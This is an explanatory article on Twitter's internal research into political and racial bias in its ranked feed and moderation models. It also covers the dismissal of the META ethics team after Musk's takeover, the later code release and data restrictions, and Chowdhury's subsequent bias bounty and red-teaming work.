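By February 2023, Musk had owned Twitter for a few months, and his ownership was a new possible cause of the amplification. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two feeds of real American users, with equal numbers from the left and right. Right-leaning accounts again gained from ranking, whichever party the user supported. They no longer had an advantage over neutral accounts once the researchers accounted for how often each account posted agitating tweets, whether Twitter had verified it, and whether Musk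 had replied to it or retweeted it since his purchase.

Interaction with Musk had the strongest association with extra visibility, and he had interacted with 17% of the right-leaning accounts and 4% of the left-leaning ones. This does not prove that his replies made accounts more visible, since he may have replied to accounts that the feed had already made prominent. Some of the political gap also remained after all the adjustments, with left-leaning accounts still losing visibility compared with neutral ones. The model explained only about a quarter of the variation between accounts.

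The results from 2020 predate Elon Musk's ownership, so his attention as owner cannot explain them. Agitating tweets might explain them, because a feed that promotes tweets with many replies also promotes tweets that provoke replies. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes research in which X's ranking gave replies far more weight than likes, although replies made up under 7% of interactions. *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2023) also connects the pursuit of engagement to its finding that tweets with links to right-leaning sites gained more exposure in discussions of COVID-19 and climate change. But neither study tested the legislators' tweets, so this explanation of the 2020 results remains a hypothesis.

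None of this shows whether the tilt changes anyone's mind. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested that on X between July and September 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the newest-first feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. A browser extension recorded what some of them would have seen on each feed. In this sample, conservative posts made up 14.6% of the newest-first feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts made up 32% and 33%.

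News organisations lost over half their share of posts on the ranked feed, and political activists gained. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), another experiment that randomly assigned people to one of the two feeds, also found less news on the ranked feed. The news sources that did appear there were less extreme and slightly more trustworthy, according to Duskin and colleagues.

The effect on opinions depended on which feed people had used before. When people who had used the newest-first feed were moved to the ranked feed, 25% of them called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. Those who were moved also became more negative about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime. Their party loyalties and their hostility towards the other party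 did not change. Switching off the ranked feed had no comparable effect on people who had started on it.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of this difference. Users who moved to the ranked feed were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts they would keep seeing after switching back to the newest-first feed. The researchers could not rule out that people who choose the newest-first feed react differently.

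If the explanation is correct, the old control group was even more useful than it seemed. Studies that compare one person's two feeds miss part of the effect of ranking, because the newest-first feed already contains accounts that the person found through the ranked one. Twitter's control users had never had the ranked feed, so it had not directly influenced whom they followed. The 2020 ratios may therefore include the effect of years of small changes in whom people followed, as well as the order in which the feed showed tweets.

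The feed had changed again by the 2024 presidential election, with about half of a typical user's ranked feed now coming from accounts the user did not follow. Such posts have no newest-first version to compare with. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, instead ran 120 automated accounts on X from October to November 2024. Thirty of them followed nobody. Among the 100 accounts that X showed most to these thirty, right-leaning ones received 31% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 21%. A new user might see a similar mix by default, but without a baseline, the difference could partly reflect how much right-leaning content there was on X.

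Accounts that followed both sides received a roughly even mix. Those that followed one side saw more of that side and less of the other. The boost for like-minded accounts was slightly larger on the left (37%) than on the right (30%). Ye and colleagues used the balanced accounts as their baseline, so these percentages cannot be compared with the 167% and 43% that Twitter's researchers found in Canada.

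## The dismissal and what became of the work

In March 2022, about a month before he bid for Twitter, Elon Musk argued that "the algorithm needs to be open source", according to Tangermann's *After Saying He Wanted an Open Algorithm*, which would let anyone read the code that ranks tweets. Musk repeated the promise in April in the announcement of the deal, which TelecomTV's *Elon Musk to Acquire Twitter* reprinted. The META team wanted something similar. Joan Deitchman, its senior engineering manager, later described it as the team that had pushed for "algorithmic transparency and algorithmic choice".

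### Waiting for the sale

The sale took six months to close. Platformer's *How a Twitter plan to counter extremism fell apart* describes how the wait affected other research groups at the company. Many people who studied the health of conversations on the site quit, and some staff said that colleagues had been told to prioritize bots and spam over projects on extremism.

Earlier in the week of the layoffs, Chowdhury told Wired that her team had been "told, in no uncertain terms, not to rock the boat." Tangermann, who quotes the remark, does not say who gave the order. It could have come from the old management, which wanted the sale to go through, or from the new management.

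The team expected Musk to close it down and hurried to publish its research first. Syme reports in *Twitter's team focused on ethics rushed to publish research papers* that six former employees described the rush to Wired. About three weeks before the takeover, the team posted a study of bias in moderation on an open-access site, where it did not have to wait for peer review. Several more papers followed around 27 October, when Musk took over.

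The publishing was more hurried than the research. Yee (2022) had already presented the moderation study at a workshop in July, and a version published in 2023 appeared at another workshop after the team was gone.

### Harmless tweets that the software marked as abusive

The moderation study concerned what Twitter called marginal abuse, meaning tweets that were unpleasant but broke no rule. A model scored every English tweet from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to be an insult, a slur or something similar. Twitter stopped recommending tweets above a certain score to people who did not follow their authors. It also used the scores to rank replies and to ask users to reconsider a post before sending it, but did not use them to delete anything.

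Earlier research had found that such models often mistake harmless posts by or about minorities for abuse. For example, a gay user may use a slur affectionately, and someone who objects to racism will probably use the word "racist". In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (2022), Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues looked for these mistakes without collecting data on anyone's race or sexuality. They compared the model's decisions with those of five human reviewers per tweet. They then trained a simpler model to predict from a tweet's words whether the first model had wrongly flagged it, and examined the 350 words, out of 6,313, most strongly associated with wrong flags.

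The list included the words "gay", "muslim" and "black", as well as the names of countries, swear words used for emphasis, and several slurs that their targets have reclaimed. It also included "conservative", "liberal", "maga", "trump" and "biden".

The way Twitter collected its training data helps explain the errors. Abuse is rare, so the company sampled tweets that the current model already scored highly or that users were likely to report. About 30% of the tweets in that sample were abusive, compared with 2% in a second sample drawn at random but weighted by views. A word that appears in both insults and ordinary conversation therefore looked more abusive in the training data than it was on Twitter. Twitter then used the model to help choose the next batch of examples, which could perpetuate the error.

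The researchers tried to correct this by adding about 46,000 randomly chosen tweets that contained the problem words. They evaluated the result on 33 keywords and left political and sexual terms for later.

For each keyword, they mainly measured the chance that the model would score an abusive tweet without the word higher than a harmless tweet with it. A perfect model would get 1 on this measure, and random guessing would get 0.5. Retraining narrowed the gap between the best and worst keywords from 0.317 to 0.264, but a broader measure of the differences among keywords fell only from 0.063 to 0.062. Results improved for some words and worsened for others, and the researchers could not find out why. The model's overall accuracy fell very slightly.

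Yee and colleagues concluded that the new model was better but called the gains in fairness minimal. Even that may overstate the gains, because they could not calculate margins of error for the summary measures, and a gap between extremes can depend on a few rare words. For example, "privileged" appeared in only 79 of the test tweets. The reviewers' labels also served as the correct answers, so if the reviewers and the model both labeled a friendly use of a slur as abuse, the study counted the model as right.

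The paper's method was more useful than its fix because it built the list of sensitive words from the model's mistakes, whereas such lists usually come from researchers' guesses about who might be harmed. The paper does not report whether Twitter deployed the retrained model.

### Race and the Home timeline

The study of race that Twitter had promised in April 2021 came out in November 2022, after Musk had bought the company. In *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline*, Belli, Yee and colleagues (2022) examined whether the ranked feed gave some racial groups' tweets more exposure. Twitter did not record its users' race, so the researchers compared American counties.

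They took everyone who tweeted between 1 and 9 September 2021 and whom they could place in a county, which came to tens of millions of users in 3,099 counties. For each user they calculated

normalised impressions = unique impressions / [(1 + tweets) × (1 + followers)]

An impression is one appearance of a tweet in someone's ranked feed. A user with 99 followers who posted nine tweets and received 500 impressions scores 500 / (10 × 100), or 0.5. The researchers called a user amplified if this score was above the national median, and tested whether the share of amplified users in a county varied with the county's racial make-up.

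| Ten points more of the county's population | Change in share of amplified users, weighted by number of Twitter users | Change with all counties equal |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.5 points | +0.6 points |
| White | −1.5 points | −0.7 points |

So users in whiter counties were slightly less likely to be amplified. The paper describes the link with the Black population as not significant, but its 95% intervals exclude zero in both versions, so the link is significant by the usual standard. It is also tiny, as the Black share of the population accounts for less than 1% of the variation between counties. The white share accounts for about 10% at most.

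A second test split the counties in half by racial make-up and compared the distributions of amplified users. The halves differed somewhat for both groups, but the paper gives no test of whether chance could explain the difference.

These results cannot show whether the feed treated Black and white users differently. In a county with many Black residents, the amplified users could all be white. Whiter counties also tend to be more rural, and the researchers did not control for that. The formula assumes that impressions rise in proportion to both followers and tweets, so a county could score differently just because its users post more often.

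A larger problem is that the study looked only at the ranked feed. Unlike the political study, it did not compare results with the control group, so it could not separate the effect of ranking from everything else that makes tweets popular. If tweets from one county got more views, the followers of people tweeting there may have been online more.

Belli and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits and released the county data so that others could add the missing controls. Their difficulty arose partly because Twitter never recorded its users' race. The company had a good reason, since this protected users' privacy, but it also made it hard to check whether Twitter's software discriminated against them.

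### The dismissal

On the evening of Thursday 3 November, Twitter emailed its staff to say they would learn the next day whether they still had jobs. Members of the META team began to find out that night. Chowdhury posted a screenshot showing that she was locked out of her email, with the words "Happy layoff eve!" About half a dozen members announced that they had lost their jobs, and Deitchman wrote that the team was gone.

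The team was dismissed no more than a few hours before most of the others laid off. Gizmodo, reporting as it happened, described the team's dismissal as the start of the mass layoffs, and *Elon Musk has laid off entire teams at Twitter, employees say* (Capelouto, 2022) listed the team among those cut by Friday afternoon. Some later accounts get the timing wrong, including *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023), which puts the cut "days before" the first mass layoffs.

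Reports also differ on how many people stayed. According to BH Novinari's *UN Human Rights Chief Türk issues open letter to Twitter's Elon Musk* (2022), the United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, sent Musk an open letter on 5 November after reports that all but two had gone. Lum, who had worked there and was in a better position to know, wrote that Twitter had let go of everyone but one. Syme also gives the number as one, and adds that this last member quit later in November.

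Former employees told Wired that the team had been working on important new research into political bias, which Bove says could have helped platforms avoid penalising particular viewpoints unfairly. Work also stopped on the dashboard and on finding what caused the right's advantage in the feed. The team had yet to follow up on the political words in the moderation study. Musk had promised free speech and open algorithms when he bought Twitter, and these projects could have shown him whether its software was treating political speech fairly.

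Twitter's head of trust and safety later said the company would rely more on AI to identify harmful content, Syme reports.

### Money or politics

Musk defended the layoffs on financial grounds, tweeting that he had no choice "when the company is losing over $4M/day", but he gave no details of the losses (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2022, *Elon Musk defends Twitter layoffs*). About half of Twitter's 7,500 employees lost their jobs that week. By January, roughly 5,000 had been fired or had left (Wagner, 2023).

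The small saving from cutting one small research team is a weak argument against Musk's explanation. Losses of $4 million a day come to almost $1.5 billion a year, and cutting almost any single team at Twitter would have made little difference to that.

In remarks that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center reproduced, Chowdhury complained that people mistook ethics research for "some like, woke liberal agenda" when it was scientific work. Triveni Gandhi, who led responsible AI at the software company Dataiku, told VentureBeat that "of course they are the first to be laid off", given what Twitter's new leaders had said about ethics, trust and security.

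The evidence that Musk singled out the team is thin. The team lost nearly everyone while the company as a whole lost half, which suggests that somebody decided Twitter could do without this kind of work. But Twitter also eliminated its human rights team, the engineers who made the site usable for disabled people, and the curators who added context to trending topics. According to a former employee whom Capelouto cites, it even cut the team building a feature Musk had recently praised, which would have let users read news articles without hitting a paywall. Cuts this indiscriminate are hard to read as a reprisal against one group of researchers. The new management may still have valued ethics work less than other work, and that would have been enough reason to cut the team.

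Companies that Musk did not own made similar cuts. Facebook's parent company disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, and Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team early in 2023, though both kept other staff working on responsible AI.

The dismissal drew more protest than the loss of a small team usually would. Türk said that the dismissal and the loss of the human rights team were not "an encouraging start", and Amnesty International USA (2022) also objected to both. Ali Alkhatib, who directed the Center for Applied Data Ethics at the University of San Francisco, told Wired that the team was one of the few company ethics groups with real credibility among academics and the public.

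### Open code and closed data

Musk did keep his promise to publish code. On 31 March 2023 Twitter released a large part of the software behind the ranked feed, but not the training data or the trained models. The documentation included the weights Twitter gave to different predicted reactions, with a predicted reply, for example, counting 27 times as much as a predicted like. Until then, outsiders could only guess how strongly the feed favoured tweets that provoke replies.

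Code like this can expose a deliberate rule, such as a bonus for one party's politicians. The release contained labels for Democratic and Republican authors, which an engineer said Twitter used only to measure the effects of changes. The company soon deleted them. But if the models learned the feed's political tilt from users' behaviour, reading all of the code might not reveal it. To measure the tilt, researchers need to know what people saw, preferably with a control group.

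In January 2026 the company, now called X, published code for a newer ranking system that relies much more on a single large model and has far fewer hand-written rules. That makes the code easier to read but less informative, because more of the system's behaviour depends on what the model has learned.

Twitter restricted access to its data during the same period in which it made the code public. For more than a decade, researchers had collected tweets mostly free of charge through the company's API, which lets other programs request data. In February 2023 Twitter announced that it would charge for this access, which Allem (2023), a scientist who used the data, called "a loss of knowledge for the world". By April the price was as high as $210,000 a month, according to Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don't forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023). In May, The Verge's *Twitter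 just closed the book on academic research* (2023) described researchers struggling to replace what had been one of the best APIs on the internet.

Researchers who study the feed have since had to build their own samples from automated accounts or volunteers who install a browser extension. These methods work, but the samples are tiny compared with the META team's.

A little of the old internal research still came out. Bandy and Lazovich (2023), in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, found that marginally abusive tweets made up a slightly smaller share of what users of the ranked feed saw, but that these users saw more of them in total because they saw more tweets overall. Tomo Lazovich had earlier written with Belli and Chowdhury about measuring inequality in Twitter's recommendations.

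The European Union has tried to restore outside access by law. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. The European Commission chose Belli as one of the experts to help with the detailed rules, according to a biography at Tech Policy Press. Those rules took effect in October 2025. That December the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Unlike the META team, researchers using the law have a claim on the company that does not depend on its executives' goodwill, but the law cannot restore the control group if X has stopped maintaining one.

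### The bounty after Twitter

Chowdhury also pursued the idea of the bias bounty outside Twitter. In October 2022, while still at the company, she helped to launch a second contest through a group called Bias Buccaneers. Entrants had to build a tool that labels pictures of faces by skin tone, age group and perceived gender. Auditors could use such a tool to check whether a collection of images leaves some people out. Because entrants were not looking for faults in an existing model, no company had to provide one.

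Chowdhury then co-founded a nonprofit, Humane Intelligence, and helped to organise a public red-teaming exercise at DEF CON, where Twitter had held its much smaller contest. In red-teaming, people try to make a system misbehave so that its makers can fix it. Chowdhury (2023), in *Submitted Written Testimony for Full Committee Hearing of the House of Representatives*, told Congress that AI companies usually did this behind closed doors and decided for themselves what to publish. The White House supported the DEF CON event, held in August 2023, at which about 2,200 people tested eight language models.

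The language models were more important to test than Twitter's partly retired image-cropping algorithm, because the models' makers were selling them or building products on them. But the companies still had to agree to take part, and Chowdhury acknowledged that the work relied heavily on volunteers and on corporate or nonprofit funding.

Her testimony also drew on her time at Twitter. She said that company teams like hers held themselves to high ethical standards, but that outsiders had no way to verify the effects of closed systems. She asked Congress to support independent access to models and to protect people who test them without permission. She noted that the Justice Department had already relaxed its policy on prosecuting well-meaning hackers, but that companies could still sue them and state laws were often vaguer than the federal one.
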